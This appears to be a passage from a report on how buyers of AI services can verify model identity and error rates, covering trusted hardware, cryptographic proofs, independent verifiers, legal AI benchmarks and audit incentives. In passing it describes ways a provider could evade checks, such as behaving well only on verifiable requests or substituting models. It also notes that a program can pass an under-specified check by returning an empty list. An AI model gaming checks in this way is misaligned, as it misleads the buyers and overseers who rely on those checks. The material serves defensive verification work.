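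However, the provider has to let customers set the seed and disclose exactly how it picks tokens. A buyer can avoid these requirements by asking for answers with no randomness, but a dishonest provider could then behave well only on those requests. The checker also needs the weights, so an outsider can't use the method on a closed model, though the model's developer could use it to find faults on its own servers. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

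### Hardware that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer whose contents even the operator can't read or alter. When it starts, the hardware calculates a short code from the loaded software and signs the code with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The buyer checks the signature and compares the code with the expected one before sending any requests.

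This can work for closed models, because a developer could publish a code calculated from the weights without revealing them. The buyer could then check that the code still matches the version it tested. Somebody would have to inspect the rest of the software to confirm that it uses those weights and doesn't pass requests to another machine. Cai and colleagues consider this approach the most robust defence against substitution, but it works only if providers agree to offer it.

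The slowdown from this protection has become fairly small. On one Nvidia H100 processor, Cai and colleagues found that it reduced output by about 15% for a single request but only 3% when the machine handled 64 at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses of about 1% to 3% on newer chips with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, and they measured speed without testing the security. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud's documentation already describes protected machines with H100 processors.

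The buyer has to trust the chip manufacturers, and the signed evidence still has gaps. Large models run on several processors at once. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's Blackwell systems, a customer can't yet get signed evidence about the software that manages the connections between processors.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the buyer check which model produced an answer without having the weights or trusting the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced the answer from the buyer's prompt. A provider that used other weights would have to break the cryptography to produce a valid proof. Someone still has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the advertised model, and *NanoZK* (2026) includes this step in its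 procedure.

These proofs are far too slow for commercial models. The zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove a computation by Llama 2 7B, a small model, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (September 2026) reported 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, with only 16 tokens of text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a somewhat larger Llama model would take 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

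*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a lighter method whose proofs take 12 milliseconds to check. Each proof is about 3.4 megabytes, which is a lot to send with a short answer. The method is also less certain, because it assumes that different models' internal calculations differ enough to tell the models apart.

### When the right model is enough

Even the right model makes mistakes, so proving that it ran does not prove that its answer is correct. The error rate can also change while the model's name stays the same. In the audit of unofficial resellers, the identification test matched all three resold versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the correct model, but they got about 63% of medical exam questions wrong, compared with 16% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A check on the model therefore has to cover anything a reseller does to the text, as well as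 the settings and instructions that the contract should already fix.

A buyer who can check that the model hasn't changed can do much less grading. Suppose the property fund has a lawyer grade 500 lease summaries from one version of the model before it signs, and she finds material errors in ten, or 2%. At $50 each, the checks cost $25,000. Repeating them every month would cost $300,000 a year, far more than the $120,000 the fund pays for the service. If the provider can show that the same version is still running with the same settings, the fund can keep relying on the first test. It would still need to grade a new sample when its leases changed or the provider retired that version.

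The provider may find this easier to promise than an error rate, because it controls which model it runs. The fund bears the risk that the first test was lucky. Ten errors in 500 are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 3.6%, and checking the model's identity does not narrow that range. A buyer of market research gains much less, because it would struggle to grade the first sample.

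## What an independent verifier would have to do

Even if the buyer can check which model wrote the answers, someone still has to grade them. Each error the grader finds helps the buyer and hurts the provider, so once a lot of money depends on the result, they will probably want an independent verifier, a third party that measures performance for the contract. Most of the verifier's work would be ordinary sampling and grading. The harder parts would be getting access to confidential material and finding someone to pay for the work without influencing the result.

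### From the buyer's questions to a result

Suppose a company's legal department asks a model 20,000 questions a year, and the provider promises that no more than 2% of the answers will contain material errors. An independent verifier would have to take seven steps.

| Step | Access the verifier needs | Confidentiality problem | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the mix of questions | The department's past questions | They reveal its disputes and may be legally privileged | A test on easier questions than the department asks |
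| Draw a random sample from live use | A full log of questions and answers | The log names clients and staff | Either side picking answers that suit it |
| Hide the sample from the provider | Control over the draw and its timing | The provider already has copies of the questions | Special treatment for the answers that count |
| Grade blind, with qualified experts | Legal databases and the documents the model used | An expert may work for the other side in a dispute | Favouring a known brand, or guessing outside one's field |
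| Report the rate and its uncertainty | The right to report bad results | Examples of errors may identify a client | Treating a rough estimate as exact |
| Retest after updates | Notice of changes to the model | Release plans are trade secrets | Applying an old result to a new model |
| Hear appeals | The experts' reasons for each grade | The provider has to see the answers it contests | Making the provider pay for a grader's mistake |

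The log has to be complete, because a department that wanted to prove a breach could delete good answers before the verifier draws a sample. The verifier can check this by comparing the number of entries with the number of requests the provider billed. It can then number the entries and pick 300 at random.

The provider has to see the questions to answer them, so the verifier can only hide which ones it will check. If the verifier draws that sample after the model has answered, the provider can no longer improve the sampled answers.

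A fixed set of secret test questions is harder to protect. The provider gets a copy of every question the verifier sends to its servers and could train on it, so each question is only safe to use once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that avoids this problem, called *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Developers submit their models to NIST, which tests them on data it keeps in a closed environment. This keeps the questions secret, but the developer has to trust NIST with its model. A company can also supply its own data and have leading models tested on it, although NIST publishes the results.

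The verifier can remove names before the experts see the legal answers, but this sometimes removes a fact that decides the question, such as which state a tenant lives in. The experts could instead work in the department's offices under a confidentiality agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement for AI developers, who could show their secrets to only part of an audit team, on site. It also says audit findings should lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

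Appeals tend to lower the measured error rate even when the experts are fair. Suppose the experts fail four good answers and pass four bad ones. The provider will appeal the four failures, but the department has no reason to suspect the bad answers that passed. The verifier should therefore also send a random share of the passed answers to another expert.

### What 300 legal answers would cost

Suppose an expert takes an hour to grade each answer and charges $200. Two experts grade every answer separately, and a third decides the 15% of answers on which they disagree. All these figures are invented.

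| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names, at $80 an hour | 75 | $6,000 |
| First expert | 300 | $60,000 |
| Second expert | 300 | $60,000 |
| Third expert, on 45 disagreements | 45 | $9,000 |
| Appeals on ten answers, with three experts each | 30 | $6,000 |
| Total | 750 | $141,000 |

Verifying a sample would cost about $7 for each of the department's 20,000 answers. Having one expert check every answer would cost $200 each, or $4 million in total. The sample size needed depends on the promised error rate and barely on how many answers the department buys, so verification is much cheaper per answer for a large buyer. A firm that asks 1,000 questions a year would pay $141 per answer for verification. For $200 per answer, it could have a lawyer check every answer and correct the mistakes.

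For its money, the department gets only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the experts find six errors in 300 answers, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. If two updates a year each required a new test, the annual cost would rise to $423,000.

If 50 legal departments split the expense of one test, each would owe $2,820. Because departments ask different mixes of questions, the verifier would have to report an error rate for each type of question and let each department apply its own weights. With four types, that leaves 75 answers per type. Even if all 75 were correct, the verifier could conclude only that the error rate for that type is probably below 4%.

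### The Stanford test of legal research tools

The closest public equivalent to this procedure is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the US. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters had said it avoided hallucinations by relying on its own trusted content. The researchers, mostly at Stanford University, noted that neither company had published evidence for its claims.

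They assembled 202 questions and registered them before the test, so they couldn't later drop any that gave inconvenient results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves.

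"Hallucination-Free?" counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis seems to have had a looser definition in mind. When someone asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named a real case that a different judge had decided. The link led to a real document, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in a narrow sense. LexisNexis later explained that it had promised real linked citations, not perfection.

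Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, on about 33%. These products date from spring 2024, so the rates are little evidence of how either company's current products perform. The first two are still a useful comparison for anyone drafting a guarantee, because Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and Lexis+ AI to only 18%. Among complete answers, nearly half of those from Ask Practical Law AI contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of those from Lexis+ AI.

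To test the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the original marks, and agreed with 85.4% of them (a kappa of 0.77). This agreement is enough to tell a rate of 17% from one of 33%, but not to enforce a promised rate of 2%.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests from Magesh and colleagues to test the Westlaw product and granted access only after they had released their first results. LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated queries, which helped keep the sample small, and Lexis+ AI's answers changed noticeably during the study. Only the vendors knew what lawyers ask in practice. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions and didn't present their figures as estimates of the error rate in ordinary use.

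A verifier working under a contract would avoid several of these problems. The legal department already has an account and a record of its own questions, so the verifier could measure the error rate on the department's real work without asking the provider what other customers do.

### Vendors that withdraw

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, has since run two larger comparisons. The first covered seven legal tasks, such as summarising documents and extracting data. An automated system graded the answers blind against reference answers (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). Lexis+ AI took part at first but withdrew from the published sections.

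The second comparison, published in October 2025, used 200 legal research questions. ChatGPT and three specialist products all scored above a group of lawyers, although the AI systems struggled with questions that spanned several jurisdictions (*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*). Accuracy was only half of each score (Legal Tech Monitor, 2025). The rest depended on whether the answer was supported by its citations and easy to understand, so a product could raise its score without making fewer errors. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025 (*Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*), so these results are also old.

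Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part in the second comparison. The legal research company vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, and told Legal Tech Monitor that the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools. That may well be true, but letting providers withdraw late biases the published scores upward, much as publishing only the best of several results does. A contract should therefore commit the provider to the result before the verifier draws the sample.

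Vendors also run their own tests. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes one in which experienced attorneys reviewed the work of Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks. Such tasks may resemble legal practice better than short questions do. But Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which also designed the benchmark, and 50 tasks are too few to show that the error rate is low, since even 50 flawless answers would be consistent with a true rate of almost 6%.

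### Who pays the verifier

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit cost, and some auditors had evidently not taken all the readings they reported.

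Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different system for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it. These plants had to use an auditor chosen for them at random, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest received 35,000 or 40,000.

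Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard, often by a small margin. The new system reduced these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The experiment changed all parts of the system together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

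Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company or bank that issues debt usually pays an agency to rate how likely investors are to get their money back. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, which found that within a single agency, the team that monitored bundles of debt judged them more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business side. Another study, by Strobl and Xia, compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

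### Which safeguards carry over to AI

The legal department and its provider could copy much of the Gujarat system. They could list several qualified verifiers in their contract and choose one by lot for each test. Each party could pay half the fee into a separate account before the draw, so that neither could withhold payment after a bad result. A different group of experts could regrade 20% of the answers. At an hour per answer, this would take 60 hours and cost $12,000.

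The accuracy bonus is harder to copy because experts may honestly disagree about a legal answer, whereas a second team can check a pollution reading by measuring again. If a grader's pay depends on matching a second expert, the grader has an incentive to predict that expert's opinion instead of giving their own. The parties could limit the bonus to clear-cut errors, such as citing a case that a higher court has overturned.

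The auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly on the day. An AI provider can't prepare in the same way for a verifier who samples answers the provider has already given.

A flat fee alone does not make a verifier independent, because the verifier may still hope to be hired again. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators of the leading AI companies keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with those companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Brundage and colleagues would go further by stopping companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and looking for ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies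 they audit.

A central pool would deal with the problem more directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because AI companies now either test their own systems or select the outsiders who do. A similar body for commercial guarantees could collect a small fee on each contract. It would need enough qualified verifiers to allow a real choice among them, and no government regulator would back it unless a law created one.

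### What existed by late 2026

In an accord the White House released on 29 September 2026, AI companies committed to having outside auditors or evaluators assess their safety controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the objection is fair, because two developers could honour the commitment with reviews of very different quality.

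In work led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, Brundage and colleagues offer a more detailed plan with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider the top two not yet feasible. The audits would examine safety and security practices across a whole company and check its claims about them. They would mostly assess processes, although an auditor with that much access could also check a published accuracy figure.

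AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the insurance company AIUC, combines an audit with technical tests. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies and operational controls. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company with the certificate, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Adversarial tests deliberately use difficult or hostile requests, so the results don't give an error rate for a customer's ordinary questions. Much like the plants in Gujarat, the vendor also chooses its own auditor, in this case from those AIUC has accredited. But AIUC has some reason to want reliable results, because it also insures agents.

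In October 2026 the AICPA (the American accountants' body) and AIUC announced a joint offering that they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over areas such as security. It also includes quarterly retesting, which would be useful for a guarantee too, but the offering still concentrates on controls and risks.

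The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) mainly aims to certify the people who assess AI. The government also considered certifying their procedures or accrediting their firms, but judged that the market wasn't ready. The roadmap leaves certification of AI products out of its scope, so it doesn't provide for measuring error rates. It notes that companies may refuse to share information for commercial reasons, a problem any verifier would face. The government set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. UKAS, the national accreditation body, is working on accreditation for certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that covers an organisation's process for managing AI.

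The American standards work deals more directly with measurement. In January 2026, NIST invited comments on draft voluntary guidance for choosing, running and reporting automated tests (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). A second publication, described in NIST's *New Report*, offers statistical methods for estimating accuracy beyond the particular questions in a test. NIST tried them on 22 models and three benchmarks. Both documents would help a verifier, but neither certifies a model or sets an acceptable error rate.

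The secret tests in AITE do measure performance, but the first ones cover quantum devices, genomics and video. NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data and states that its reports don't endorse any product. The option to supply its own data would be most useful to the legal department, but the programme's first phase accepts only a very limited number of outside tests. The department could not currently use any of these schemes to find out whether its provider had kept a promise of 2%.

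### Making the grading cheaper

Sampling already costs far less than checking every answer, and AI can reduce the cost further without deciding what counts as an error. Suppose the verifier draws 3,000 answers instead of 300 and has an AI grader flag suspicious ones. If 2% of the answers are wrong, and the grader flags 80% of the wrong answers and 3% of the correct ones, it will flag about 136. Experts check all of these and 164 chosen at random from the rest, without knowing which answers the AI flagged.

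The verifier counts the errors in the flagged group, estimates the errors among the other answers by scaling up from the random 164, and adds the two. Experts check only 300 answers, but the result is about as precise as if they had checked 690 chosen at random. A worse AI grader would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, because the random group would still represent whatever the grader missed. But the department would have to let the grader read ten times as many confidential answers, so it would probably want to run the grader on its own computers.

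Experts can still disagree even if sampling is cheaper, so the contract has to specify how many of them must reject an answer before it counts as an error. The verifier can also report the share of answers that at least one expert rejected, which would show the department how much the measured error rate depends on that rule.

### When the model knows more than the grader

The lawyers in the Vals comparison scored below the AI products. If a model answers legal questions more accurately than the expert who grades it, the expert may reject a correct answer because it is unfamiliar, or miss a subtle mistake. Better models could therefore make expert grading less reliable just as their error rates become low enough to guarantee.

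Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A lawyer who grades an answer with an hour and the model's sources may find a mistake that she would have made herself when answering from memory. The contract can make checking easier by requiring the model to quote the passage that supports each important claim. An appeal lets the provider show that a surprising answer was right. These measures help less with omissions, because a grader who doesn't know about an exception to a rule may not notice that the answer left it out.

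The verifier can also test the graders by adding, for example, 30 answers with known mistakes to the sample without telling them. This would cost an extra $6,000 for one grader. If the graders find only 15, they are probably missing about half of the real errors too, and a measured rate of 2% could mean a true rate of about 4%. The planted mistakes need to be as subtle as the model's own, or the test will make the graders look better than they are. Writing such subtle mistakes may require somebody who knows more than the graders.

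For some tasks, the parties can avoid human grading almost entirely. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules. If the model writes a proof in the right format, the checker can confirm it even if no one at the company could have found it. The provider could then promise that every accepted answer comes with a valid proof, without anyone having to estimate an error rate from a sample.

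The same approach works for some software, provided somebody states exactly what the program must do. The statement can be wrong. If it requires a sorting program to put its output in order but doesn't require the output to contain all the original items, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. A person therefore has to read the statement carefully, though that is usually much less work than reading the proof. The legal department can't get this kind of proof for most of its questions, because whether a court would enforce a clause depends on how judges read it.
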